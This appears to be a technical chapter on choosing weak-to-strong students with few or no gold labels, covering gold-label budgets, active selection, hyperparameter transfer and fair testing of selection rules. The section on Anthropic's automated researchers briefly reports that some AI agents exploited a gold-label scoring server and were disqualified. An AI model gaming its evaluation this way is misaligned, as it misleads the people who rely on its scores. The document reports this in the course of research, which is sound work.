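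Switching on a strong penalty partway through training can trigger a stopping rule meant to detect overfitting. The penalty raises the total loss and may change many predictions, so Label Wave could return the last model trained without it. The developer can avoid this by restarting the count of prediction changes once training has settled after the switch. Group DRO has no such switch, but its weights can keep shifting between supervisors, so stopping later can also change whose labels the student mostly learns from.

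An invariance penalty can delay the student's drift towards mistakes that only one supervisor makes, which could give the developer more time to stop training. Stopping early can also help against errors that the supervisors share, but only if the student learns those errors after it learns the truth.

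## What unlabelled data cannot settle and what a few gold labels add

None of the selection rules discussed so far uses gold labels, and each can rank a student that copies its supervisors' mistakes above a truthful one. A short calculation shows that the information they lack for comparing any two candidates is a single number, and a few dozen gold labels are often enough to estimate it.

### The part of a comparison that needs gold labels

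Let h and k be the scores that two candidates give to each input, and let f be the correct score. ‖h‖² is the average of h² over all inputs, and ⟨f, h⟩ is the average of the product f·h. The squared-error risk of h is then ‖h − f‖². If we expand the risks of both candidates and subtract, ‖f‖² cancels:

‖h − f‖² − ‖k − f‖² = ‖h‖² − ‖k‖² − 2⟨f, h − k⟩

A negative result means h is better. The developer can compute ‖h‖² and ‖k‖² from unlabelled inputs, so only the last term needs gold labels.

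This follows from algebra alone, so it holds however the two candidates were produced. They can differ in penalty strength, stopping time or the mixture of supervisors they learned from, as long as both are finished before the developer uses the gold labels to compare them.

In the earlier V-REx example, raising λ from 0 to 100 lowered a student's confidence from 85% to 67% without changing any of its answers. On a scale from −1 for a certain no to +1 for a certain yes, its scores shrink from ±0.7 to ±0.34. If the student answers a share a of the questions correctly, the risk of the confident version minus that of the cautious one is

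0.49 − 0.1156 − 0.72 · (2a − 1)

The confident version is therefore better if a is above 76%, the midpoint between the two confidence levels. Unlabelled inputs are enough to calculate everything in this expression except a.

A developer without gold labels must replace f in the last term with a substitute. Validation on weak labels uses f + e, where e is the supervisor's error. This shifts the comparison by −2⟨e, h − k⟩, which favours whichever candidate follows the supervisor's errors more closely.

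When the candidates h and k give yes-or-no answers, scored +1 and −1, ‖h‖² and ‖k‖² both equal one and cancel. The squared-error risk is then four times the error rate, and h − k is zero wherever the candidates agree. So only gold labels for examples where they disagree help determine which is more accurate.

Errors in the gold labels that average out to zero for each input make the estimate noisier without biasing it, but systematic errors bias it. If the people who provide the gold labels make the same systematic errors as the weak supervisors, a candidate that has learned those errors is scored as correct when it repeats them.

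### Which errors a student absorbs

Li and Cai use this identity to study which weak supervisors a student should learn from. They allow the supervisors' errors to be related in any way, but assume a linear student, such as linear regression on a frozen network's features. Training such a student on a weighted mixture of the supervisors' labels gives the same result as training one student per supervisor and mixing their predictions with the same weights. Choosing the weights is therefore another way of choosing among finished candidates.

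A linear student learns only the part of its supervisor's error that it can represent. If the student fits by ordinary least squares, its risk is the risk it would have after training on gold labels plus the average square of the error it learns.

In one of their examples, A is 2 and the supervision has an average squared error of 5, made up of components of size 4 and 1. A student that can represent only the small component has a risk of 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than the supervision's error. A student that can represent only the large component has a risk of 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher.

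A less accurate supervisor can therefore be the better teacher. Suppose supervisor 1 has a squared error of 2, half of which the student absorbs, and supervisor 2 has a squared error of 4, none of which it absorbs. The student should learn from supervisor 2 alone. Li and Cai prove that weighting supervisors by their own errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting, relative to the lowest risk the student could reach. In their simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all patterns and 0.34 when they were more structured. How often a less accurate supervisor is the better teacher in practice is an open question.

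Invariance penalties and early stopping also work as filters. A given setting may remove the supervisors' errors or some of the truth, depending on what the errors are, and we can't identify the errors from predictions alone.

### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Li and Cai show with a small example that the missing information can change the decision. Each input has three properties, u, z and v, which are independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use u and z but not v. The two supervisors give the scores

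g₁ = 2u + z + v and g₂ = −2u + z − v

so the students trained on them learn 2u + z and −2u + z. With weight t on supervisor 1 and 1 − t on supervisor 2, the mixed student is (4t − 2)u + z.

The truth is ½u + v in one world and −½u − v in the other. The inputs, the supervisors' labels and every student that a developer could train are the same in both. To get the student's risk, we add up the squared differences in the coefficients of u, z and v:

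- with truth ½u + v: (4t − 2.5)² + 1 + 1
- with truth −½u − v: (4t − 1.5)² + 1 + 1

| Weights on supervisors 1 and 2 | Risk if the truth is ½u + v | Risk if the truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| 5/8 and 3/8 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 3/8 and 5/8 | 3 | 2 |

The best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other. Without gold labels, any procedure has an expected regret of at least 0.25 in one of the two worlds, no matter how much unlabelled data it uses, and equal weights achieve exactly 0.25.

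The two best students are ½u + z and −½u + z. Both have an average square of 1.25, so the known terms in the identity cancel when we compare them. The students differ by u, so the choice between them depends only on the unknown ⟨f, u⟩, which is +½ in one world and −½ in the other. A few gold labels would settle its sign.

Unlabelled data also do not show whether the student improves on its supervisor. A student trained only on supervisor 1 has a risk one point higher than the supervisor's in the first world and three points lower in the second.

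### Assumptions that shrink the gap, and what the rest costs

With m supervisors, the developer needs at most m − 1 such numbers to find the best weights, however large the student is. Some assumptions reduce this further.

If the developer knows exactly how the supervisors learned from the truth, for instance by least squares on known features, then the supervisors' labels reveal every part of the truth that at least one supervisor can represent. The rest stays hidden, which matters only if the students' predictions extend into it by different amounts.

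Even when supervisors are perfectly trained, unlabelled data may not be enough to tell which one produces the better student. Suppose the truth is either u + v + 2z or u + v − 2z, supervisor 1 can represent only u, and supervisor 2 can represent only v. The student has a single feature, u − v + 2z, and learns a positive multiple of it from supervisor 1 and a negative multiple from supervisor 2. If the truth contains +2z, the student trained by supervisor 1 has a risk of 4.8 and the one trained by supervisor 2 has a risk of 7.5. If the truth contains −2z, the two risks swap. Both supervisors have a risk of 5 in either case, so knowing their accuracy would not help to choose between the students.

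Another assumption is similar to a label model's but concerns the students. Each supervisor's score must be a multiple of the truth plus an error unrelated to the predictions of students trained on the *other* supervisors. If there are at least three supervisors and each student's predictions correlate with the truth, this assumption leaves only an overall scale unknown. Shared errors generally violate it, because a student that learns an error from one supervisor makes predictions related to the same error in another.

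A developer can also assume a limit on how far the truth lies from some reference guess, such as the supervisors' average. This gives a range for the risk difference between two candidates, and if the range excludes zero, the developer can choose between them without gold labels. But the developer cannot check any of these assumptions with unlabelled data, and nobody has exact training equations for language models.

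Gold labels on random inputs supply whatever remains unknown. Li and Cai bound the expected regret by

v² · d / n

where n is the number of gold labels and d measures how much of the comparison is still unresolved, at most m − 1. The factor v² bounds the average squared distance between a gold label and the developer's reference guess at any input. For labels of ±1 and a guess of zero, v² is 1. With ten supervisors and no further assumptions, 180 gold labels guarantee an expected regret of at most 0.05 in squared error. If known training rules reduce d to 2, 40 labels are enough, and with a single unknown scale 20 are.

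They also prove that no method can improve on the order of this bound in the worst case, though the constant in that proof is small. All their experiments use synthetic data, and their results hold for squared loss and linear students. Fine-tuning a whole language model is not linear in the labels, so the regret bound does not cover it, but the identity for two finished candidates still holds.

### A label budget for two candidates

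Suppose two candidates disagree on 10% of yes-or-no questions, and one is three percentage points more accurate than the other. Exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so that 10% of questions splits into 6.5% where the better candidate is right and 3.5% where the worse one is. The better candidate is therefore right on 65% of the disagreements.

The developer labels n randomly chosen disagreements and picks the candidate that wins more of them. If d is the disagreement rate and g the accuracy gap, the normal approximation gives the number of labels needed to pick the better one 95% of the time:

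n ≈ 1.645² · [(d/g)² − 1]

For d = 10% and g = 3%, this is 27.4, so the developer needs about 28 gold labels. Labelling random inputs instead would take about 280 labels, because the candidates agree on nine in ten inputs.

| Disagreement rate | Accuracy gap | Gold labels on disagreements | Gold labels on random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 9 | 90 |
| 10% | 3 points | 28 | 280 |
| 10% | 1 point | 270 | 2,700 |
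| 30% | 3 points | 270 | 900 |

In the example with three supervisors, the truthful student is always right, so one gold label on an input where the two students disagree would be enough to rank the truthful student above the one that copies the supervisors' shared errors.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) proves that a developer checking whether an updated model is worse than the old one needs fewer labels if they label only the inputs on which the two models disagree. The number of labels needed falls in proportion to the disagreement rate, so a rate of 10% cuts it to a tenth. A method that ignores the models' predictions when it chooses inputs cannot match this. The median disagreement rate ranged from below 0.1% to 15% across types of update, so the reduction ranged from a few-fold to more than a thousandfold.

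The developer does not know the accuracy gap between the two candidates in advance, but a wrong choice loses little accuracy when the gap is small. If the gap is one point, a developer who labels 28 examples on which the candidates disagree will pick the worse one about 30% of the time, for an average loss of 0.3 points.

Showing that one candidate is better takes more labels than choosing one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the three-point gap with a significance test at the 5% level, the developer would need about 85 labels on disagreements instead of 28. In an example from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), with 500 random test items and a true gap of two points, such a test detects the gap only about a quarter of the time. When it does, the measured gap averages about four points. A developer who picks the winner on a small sample should therefore not trust the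 measured margin.

Labels on the inputs where two candidates disagree are enough to compare their accuracy, but some other measures, such as F1, also depend on the inputs where they agree. Suppose candidates h and k both answer yes to 20 inputs, h alone answers yes to 10 more, four of them correctly, and the correct answer to every other input is no. If all 20 shared yes answers are correct, k has the higher F1, 0.91 against 0.89. If only five are correct, h has the higher F1, 0.46 against 0.34.

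*When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (2026) found that once all disagreements had labels, 79% of the choices in its reserved test cases were certain to be within 0.01 of the best F1. Also labelling some agreements settled the choice to that tolerance with about 75 labels on average, compared with 500 for labelling everything.

The problem is worse for models that can decline to answer when unsure. In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026), labelling every input on which the models disagreed, about 21% of the total, was never enough to determine which model best balanced answering against declining. Certifying the best model required labels on a further 41–42% of the inputs.

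### Many candidates and overfitting the selection

Suppose the best of a hundred candidates leads each of the other 99 by three points and disagrees with each on 10% of the questions. To keep the total chance of a wrong choice below 5%, the developer can limit the chance of error in each of the 99 comparisons to 0.05%. This takes about 1,100 labels on random inputs, roughly four times as many as a single comparison. The increase is far smaller than 99-fold because every comparison uses the same labels.

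This figure is conservative because many checkpoints are nearly identical. Li and Cai simulated the effect of such overlap on the number of gold labels needed to tell, for every supervisor at once, whether the student beats it. As the number of supervisors grew from 2 to 256, the number of labels stayed at 100 to 110 when the comparisons were duplicates of one another, but rose from 175 to 749 when they were unrelated.

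Blending candidates takes more labels than picking one. Li and Cai's simulations measured regret, scaled by the number of labels and the noise, as the number of supervisors grew from 2 to 512. It rose from 0.5 to 7.1 when a single supervisor was best, and from 1 to 511 when the best choice was a mixture of all of them. A developer with few gold labels should therefore choose one candidate or blend only a handful.

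With too few labels, the developer overfits the selection by picking a candidate that happened to do well on the labelled sample. Suppose one candidate is 80% accurate, 99 others are 77% accurate, and their errors are independent. On 100 gold labels, each score has a standard error of about four points, so the luckiest of the 99 scores about 87%. It will usually beat the 80% candidate and look ten points better than it is.

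Accuracy drops by only three points here, but it can drop further if the pool contains many poor candidates. A coarser grid of settings reduces this risk. Shortlisting candidates by weak accuracy also reduces it, but may remove the truthful students first.

The developer should also finalize the list of candidates before looking at the gold labels. If the developer sees good scores near λ = 100 and trains ten more candidates around that value, the same labels have influenced both the list and the choice. New candidates need fresh labels or a wider margin for error, as Li and Cai point out. The developer also needs a separate gold set to report the winner's accuracy. With several hundred gold labels, using them to choose a candidate is worth comparing with simply training on them, which Zhu and colleagues often found more effective.

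### Active model selection

When many candidates disagree in different places, some labels are more informative than others. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* presents CODA, a method that chooses which input to label next:

1. Add up the candidates' predicted probabilities for each input and take the most likely class as a provisional label.
2. Compare each candidate with the provisional labels to get a first estimate of how often it confuses each class with every other.
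3. From these estimates, compute the probability that each candidate is the most accurate.
4. Ask an expert to label the input that should reduce the uncertainty about the best candidate the most.
5. Update the estimates and return to step 3.

The researchers tested CODA on 26 image and text tasks with more than 3,500 trained models. It found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 gold labels in over half the tasks, and with fewer than 100 in over 80%. It had the lowest regret, summed over the first 100 labels, in 18 of the 26 tasks. In one task, its summed regret was 2.4, compared with 364.8 for random labelling.

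For four of the tasks, the candidates were checkpoints from ordinary training, invariant risk minimization, group DRO and CORAL. Choosing among them is similar to the choice a developer of invariance methods faces. The table shows the summed regret for these tasks and for CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical.

| Task | Possible answers | Random labelling | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
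| Land use in satellite images | Many | 189.7 | 70.0 |
| Animals in wildlife photographs | Many | 287.0 | 201.7 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Two | 175.2 | 288.7 |
| Toxic online comments | Two | 140.9 | 318.6 |
| Grammatical sentences (CoLA) | Two | 368.1 | 2,226.7 |

CODA did worse than random labelling on all three of these two-answer tasks, but better on the six other language tasks, most of which also have two answers. The researchers attribute the failures on toxic comments and CoLA to unbalanced classes combined with models that favour one class. The best model for toxic comments was right on 98% of the common class but only 54% of the rare one. On CoLA, CODA overestimated how balanced the classes were, so it ended up choosing a model that gave the same answer to every sentence.

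In weak-to-strong training, CODA's provisional labels are a further risk. They come from a vote among the candidates, so if most candidates copy the supervisors' mistakes, the labels will contain those mistakes and CODA will start by rating the imitators above the truthful students. Gold labels on the disagreements can correct this, but that uses some of the labelling budget. The consensus labels also provide much of CODA's advantage, since removing them clearly raised regret over the early gold labels.

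Candidates trained on the same weak labels are especially likely to mislead a vote, but separately trained models can too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the vote had supplied the provisional labels, at least 6% of the best model's answers would have been marked wrong when they were right.

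*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a single model is sampled repeatedly. The samples make the same mistakes, so their agreement can be a good guide to which answers are right while their accuracy stays low. Checkpoints from one run may behave similarly.

If the developer suspects that most candidates are imitators, a safer approach is to start with equal ratings for all of them and label randomly chosen inputs on which they disagree. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) uses a similar rule as a baseline for language models whose inputs arrive one at a time. The baseline labels a random selection of the inputs where the models' written answers differ by more than a small threshold.

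### Gold labels that miss rare inputs

A random sample of gold labels can miss an entire kind of input. If that kind makes up a share p of all inputs, n random labels miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, the probability is 75% with 28 labels, 37% with 100 and 6% with 280.

Li and Cai calculate the regret this causes in a model with several separate kinds of input. If kind ℓ has frequency p_ℓ, the correct score there can be anything between −B_ℓ and B_ℓ, and the gold labels contain no errors, the smallest worst-case regret that any method can achieve is

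Σ p_ℓ · B_ℓ² · (1 − p_ℓ)ⁿ

Suppose there are ten kinds of input, and the rarer ones have larger stakes, so that p_ℓ · B_ℓ² is 1 for each. If each kind makes up a tenth of the inputs, 100 gold labels reduce the regret from 10 to less than 0.001. If each makes up only 0.1%, the same 100 labels leave it at 9. Yet the candidates' average squares and products are the same in both cases, and the known part of the identity uses nothing else. The developer therefore cannot work out from those averages how many gold labels are enough.

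Labelling inputs on which the candidates disagree helps when those inputs include the rare ones. Suppose two candidates disagree on 10% of all inputs, including every member of a group that makes up 1%. A tenth of the disagreements then come from that group, so a random sample of 28 disagreements has only about a 5% chance of missing it. If the candidates agree on the whole group, missing it does not harm the choice between them, although both may be wrong there.

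The group may still be too small to affect the choice of candidate. In the celebrity photographs, for example, 100 random gold labels would include about one blond man. A developer who cares about the worst group should reserve some of the gold labels for each group. To estimate overall accuracy from that sample, the developer must then weight each group's accuracy by the group's true share of the inputs.

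Without group labels, the developer can cluster the unlabelled inputs and get gold labels for some inputs in every cluster. This works for inputs that look unusual, but not for a group that differs only in how often the supervisors are wrong.

More gold labels do not help with inputs that no expert can judge. These inputs cannot enter the gold set, so the probability that n labels include none of them, (1 − p)ⁿ, stays at 1 however large n becomes. The developer can compare candidates only on questions that experts can answer, or on easier tasks, and has to assume that the ranking carries over to the rest.

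## Tuning where labels can be trusted and carrying the settings over

A developer who has no gold labels for the target task may have them for other tasks, such as easier questions that people can check or similar problems that somebody has already labelled carefully. The developer can choose the penalty strength and stopping time on these tuning tasks, then train on the target task with those settings fixed. The choice uses no weak labels from the target task, so it cannot reward a student for copying the target supervisors. The strategy assumes that settings which do well on the tuning tasks also do well on the target.

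The tuning tasks should reproduce the target task's whole setup, so students should train on weak labels there too, and the developer should use the gold labels only to score the students. If the students trained on gold labels, there would be no supervisor errors for the penalty to remove, and the best λ might well be zero.

### What has to carry over

Let a(λ) be the accuracy of setting λ on the tuning task and b(λ) its accuracy on the target. Suppose the two differ by a constant c, give or take at most ε, for every setting. If s is the best setting on the tuning task and t the best on the target, then

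b(t) − b(s) ≤ [a(t) + c + ε] − [a(s) + c − ε] ≤ 2ε

The last step holds because a(t) cannot exceed a(s), so the regret is at most 2ε however much harder the target is. Even if every student scores 30 points lower on the target, this does not add to the regret as long as the differences between settings stay the same.

A high rank correlation between tuning and target scores doesn't guarantee that the same setting is best on both tasks. Suppose five penalty strengths score 80, 79, 72, 68 and 60% on the tuning task and 70, 78, 66, 62 and 55% on the target. Only the top two have swapped places, so the rank correlation is 0.9, but a developer who picks the best setting on the tuning task loses eight points on the target. If the bottom two had swapped instead, the correlation would still be 0.9 and the developer would lose nothing.

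The earlier stopping-time calculation shows how the assumption can fail. In that example, the student learned the truth at rate 1 and the supervisor's error at rate 0.05, and the best stopping time was 3.2. The table applies that time to two other tasks. Its last column instead applies a rule, the discrepancy principle, which stops training when the student's distance from the weak labels equals the supervisor's distance from the truth (0.25 in every row).

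| Task | Best time | Distance from truth at best time | Distance at time 3.2 | Distance under the discrepancy principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning task | 3.2 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.04 |
| Truth four times slower to learn | 8.9 | 0.044 | 0.207 | 0.105 |
| Error ten times faster to learn | 1.75 | 0.115 | 0.161 | 0.188 |

On the task where the true signal is learned more slowly, the fixed stopping time ends training so early that the student barely improves on its supervisor. The discrepancy principle adapts to the slower learning but does worse than the fixed stopping time on the other two tasks.

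A developer with several gold-labelled tasks can test whether settings carry over by leaving out one task at a time. They choose settings on the remaining tasks, train with them on the task left out, and compare the result with that of the best setting for that task. Splitting one task's examples would not test this, because the supervisor would make the same kinds of mistakes in both halves.

### How well settings transfer in practice

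In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran such a test for direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on pairs of better and worse replies. They varied the learning rate and β, a setting that balances fitting the data against staying close to the starting model and so plays a role much like that of λ. They chose the best of nine combinations on one preference dataset and applied it to another. The table gives the regret on a scale from 0 for the best of the nine to 1 for the worst.

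| Model size (billions of parameters) | 0.6 | 1.7 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret after the change of dataset | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best setting on the first dataset was the worst on the second. Similarly, the setting chosen for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was the worst one for the 4-billion-parameter model. This matters when tuning on a small student to save compute, as one might in weak-to-strong training. The study covers only one pair of datasets, with one training run per combination, so it shows that transfer can fail completely but not how often.

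Mahadik and colleagues recommend short training runs on the target instead. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90. But ranking the short runs requires a trustworthy score on the target, which a developer without gold labels does not have.

Transfer worked better in a study that pooled many tuning tasks. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained programs to control robots and play video games from recorded data. For each algorithm, they pooled the best 10% of runs from every tuning environment and used the median of each numerical setting. On 25 environments not used to choose them, these settings scored 0.70 on average, compared with 0.47 for a software library's defaults, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 matches the recorded data. Full tuning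 on each environment reached 0.93, so the transferred settings achieved half of the gain over the defaults that full tuning did.

The median probably helps because good settings occupy broad regions that overlap between tasks, whereas the single best run on one task is partly due to luck. A developer could choose λ the same way, by taking the median, on a logarithmic scale, of all the values that did well. The evidence is indirect, though, because these experiments had no weak supervisor whose mistakes a program could learn.

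Similarity between tasks matters too. In *PMO-Dock* (2026), a molecule-design benchmark, three of four methods lost more performance when their settings came from a different category of task, while the fourth showed little difference. *Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters* (2025) tried 200 settings on eight tasks. Of the 24 that succeeded at predicting ad clicks, 14 succeeded on at least one other task and only four on two or more.

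An older comparison comes from research on learning separate factors of an image, such as shape and position, without labels. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) measured how often a transferred setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model. The transferred setting did so in 80.7% of trials on the same dataset with a new random seed, but in only 59.3% on a randomly chosen dataset, and in 54.9%, close to chance, when the measure of success could also change. A follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), found consistent transfer only between a dataset and a coloured version of it. Even good settings did not show which random seeds would do well on the new dataset. For the same reason, a developer who trains several students with one frozen λ still needs a way to choose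 among them.

### Easy tasks as a substitute for hard ones

Developers can tune on easy tasks, where people can provide reliable gold labels, but this tends to favour penalties that are too weak because the supervisor makes fewer mistakes on those tasks. Suppose a stronger penalty prevents a student from copying half of its supervisor's mistakes but makes it wrong on another 2% of all questions. If the supervisor errs on 2% of the easy questions, the stronger penalty gains one percentage point of accuracy and loses two, so the developer rejects it. If the supervisor errs on 30% of the hard questions, the same penalty would have gained 15 points and lost two on those questions.

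The developer can counter this by using a less capable supervisor on the easy tasks, so that its error rate is close to the rate expected on the hard task. The kinds of mistakes should also match, because a small model that makes mistakes when it lacks knowledge is a poor substitute for a capable one that is biased toward long answers.

It is also hard to know which tasks are easy. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the answers of thousands of language models. Human measures such as school grade and expert ratings mostly correlated weakly with these estimates. This could help a developer, because questions that people can label easily may include many that a supervisor gets wrong. Comparing how often several supervisors disagree on the tuning and target tasks gives a rough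 check of the tasks' relative difficulty without gold labels, although it misses errors the supervisors share.

Kordi and colleagues then sorted each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty and trained models on one level at a time. Models improved most on levels close to the one they had trained on. On distant levels, they sometimes did worse than before training. Earlier studies had found that training on easy data worked almost as well as training on hard data, but some compared only two or three broad levels, often rated by people. All these experiments concern what a model learns from easy examples, so they give only indirect evidence about settings chosen on easy examples.

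*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) provides more direct evidence by testing whether the best learning rate for a narrow network is also best for a wider one. The best learning rate transferred almost perfectly when measured on the easiest quarter of the validation examples. On the hardest 5%, it fell as the network grew, and transfer was noticeably worse. A developer who looked only at easy examples would have concluded that the learning rate was safe to carry over.

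Canavan and colleagues tested a form of easy-to-hard selection on language models. They combined probes, in some cases giving more weight to those that scored well on an easy set with gold labels, but these weighted combinations were not reliable either. In another test, they trained a single probe on the easy set and used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. The probe ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter model.

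A developer can check for this problem by tuning on easier tasks and testing on harder ones, up to the hardest that experts can still label. If regret grows steadily with the difference in difficulty, it will probably be even larger on a target that nobody can label.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) tested AI agents that searched for weak-to-strong methods with almost unlimited feedback. A supervisor model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled data for a student with 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods by hand and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. They reached 0.97 after five days and a combined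 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

The agents had no gold labels in their workspaces, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR score computed from gold labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set therefore served as a validation set. Some agents also exploited the scoring system, and the researchers disqualified those entries. They report that only a very strict cap of around ten submissions over hundreds of hours would have prevented this.

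Even honest use of such a server inflates the best score. Suppose the test set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the students are about 80% accurate, and the gap between supervisor and ceiling is ten points. The standard error of a student's accuracy is then 1.3 points, or 0.13 in PGR. If 100 equally good students made independent errors, the best score would be about 2.5 standard errors above that student's true accuracy, which adds 0.3 to its PGR. In practice, similar students would make similar errors, so the inflation would be smaller.

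This kind of luck probably explains little of the rise to 0.97, because the best method also did well on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the method had a PGR of 0.94 for checking mathematics and 0.47 for checking computer code, where the best hand-tuned result was about half that. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's answers before any training, which were much less accurate for code.

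The researchers allowed hyperparameter tuning on the new tasks but no changes to the methods. The results are therefore good evidence that a method can carry over, but they do not show how well it would have worked with its settings unchanged.

The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, but here its best configuration gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they did not draw out the larger model's judgements well enough, since they tried only one simple way of asking it to choose between two replies. A single trial is not enough to tell whether this was the cause or the method itself failed.

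Their experience also shows why a separate split of the same task is not enough. They had set aside harder mathematics and coding questions to test generalisation, but methods that exploited dataset-specific patterns did well on those too, so they recommend testing on entirely new datasets. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) likewise recommends held-out evaluation as the default for automated research. In its experiments on recordings of Quran recitation, a seemingly decisive gap between agents' raw scores disappeared once the agents knew about a held-out split, though they still differed in how they handled rare events.

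### A selection rule on new tasks

A selection rule, like a setting, can fail to carry over to new datasets. Zaveri tested this with the rule described earlier, which picks from a shortlist of sixteen candidates. Zaveri designed the rule on two image datasets, then fixed it before training anything on two others, one of wildlife photographs and one of car interiors.

The rule gained 0.44 points over source validation on the wildlife photographs and lost 0.25 on the car interiors, for the average gain of 0.1 reported earlier. Individual domains ranged from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3. The rule's picks scored better on the held-out source domains, but that was almost guaranteed because the shortlist always included source validation's own pick, so only the target accuracies could show whether the rule helped.

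Afterwards, Zaveri compared nine alternatives to source validation on all four datasets. None met criteria that included an average gain of at least 0.1 points and more wins than losses. Zaveri also chose the best rule on three datasets and applied it to the fourth, repeating this for each dataset. The chosen rules scored 0.4 points lower on average than always using source validation.

The version with a shortlist of eight lost 0.4 points on average in the comparison of alternatives, although the confirmation results seem to suggest such a rule. In those results, the pick won five times and lost three when it ranked between second and eighth in source validation, and lost all six times when it ranked lower. Zaveri points out that the rule would need new data, since the confirmation results would have helped to design it.

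### How the choice of a rule leaks gold labels

A rule that uses no gold labels when it runs can still depend on them. If a researcher tries ten label-free rules on a task, scores the students they pick against gold labels, and publishes the best-scoring rule, the gold labels have helped to choose the student, so the published result on that task is partly an oracle result.

In Zaveri's confirmation, the differences between the two rules had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points across the fourteen tasks. Suppose ten new rules each perform the same as the standard one on average, but their gains vary by that much from task to task, independently of each other. Over eight development tasks, each rule's average gain has a standard error of 1.6/√8, or about 0.57 points. The best of ten such averages lies about 1.5 standard errors above zero, so the rule with the highest average would appear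 to gain almost 0.9 points despite being no better than the standard one. This apparent gain would be smaller if the ten rules were similar to each other.

The leak can also pass through details that do not look like part of the rule:

- a threshold or weight that the researcher set after seeing test results
- a search range that the researcher narrowed around values that had worked
- the layer of a network from which a method reads activations. Canavan and colleagues used the layer that worked best for one method on the unmodified version of a maths dataset that they later altered for their tests.

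In the agents' work at Anthropic, one method with a PGR of 0.93 adjusts the student using a consistency score. It needs no gold labels to run, but the agents used gold-label scores to develop it, so the 0.93 does not measure what a developer without such scores would have achieved.

Researchers can legitimately use gold labels to design a rule if the labels come from tasks other than the one they report results on. Designing the rule is then itself a form of transfer, and they can test it like any other.

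### A fair test of a selection rule

These problems suggest a procedure for testing any rule that claims to work without gold labels:

1. Divide the gold-labelled tasks into development tasks and test tasks, keeping all versions of a task on the same side.
2. Use the development tasks freely to design the rule. Then write down the rule, its constants, how it breaks ties, the training methods, and the full range of settings and checkpoints.
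3. On each test task, train all the candidates on weak labels and let the rule pick one without access to gold labels.
4. Record every pick before computing any gold-label score.
5. Score all the candidates once, and report the rule's pick beside a random choice and the oracle.
6. If the results lead to a change in the rule, treat these test tasks as development tasks from then on.

Keeping all versions of a task on the same side of the split prevents settings from being tuned on a near-copy of the test task. Omi and colleagues did this when building a system to recommend algorithms. They held out each family of environments in turn, with all its datasets, and tuned only on the rest. The system's recommendations scored 0.03 below the best algorithm, while always recommending the algorithms that were best on average scored 0.09 below it.

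Step 5 scores every candidate because the oracle requires it, but the rule's designer sees the scores only after the picks are final. DomainBed's limit of twenty queries serves a similar purpose when researchers do need gold labels during selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also mention adding random noise to each accuracy before reporting it, so that a validation set stays reliable when it is reused. The noise makes it harder to fit a method to individual labels, but it also hides small real differences.

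A random choice has an expected accuracy equal to the average over all the candidates, so nobody needs to simulate it. The share of the possible gain that a rule achieves is

(rule − random) / (oracle − random)

If the candidates average 74%, the best reaches 82% and the rule's pick scores 76%, the rule has achieved a quarter of the possible gain over picking at random. If the candidates average 76%, the same pick is no better than a random one would be on average. The report should also include results for settings carried over unchanged from the development tasks, validation on weak labels and ordinary training, since a new rule is useful only if it beats these simpler options.

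The number of tasks limits what such a test can detect, and adding training seeds or questions per task cannot make up for having too few tasks. If g is the rule's true average gain and σ is the standard deviation of its gain across tasks, the test needs about 7.8 · σ²/g² tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level. With σ at 1.6 points, as in Zaveri's confirmation, detecting a gain of one point takes about 20 tasks, and detecting a gain of half a point takes about 80. With 14 tasks, that study could reliably detect only gains of about 1.2 points or more, so it could have missed a smaller real benefit.
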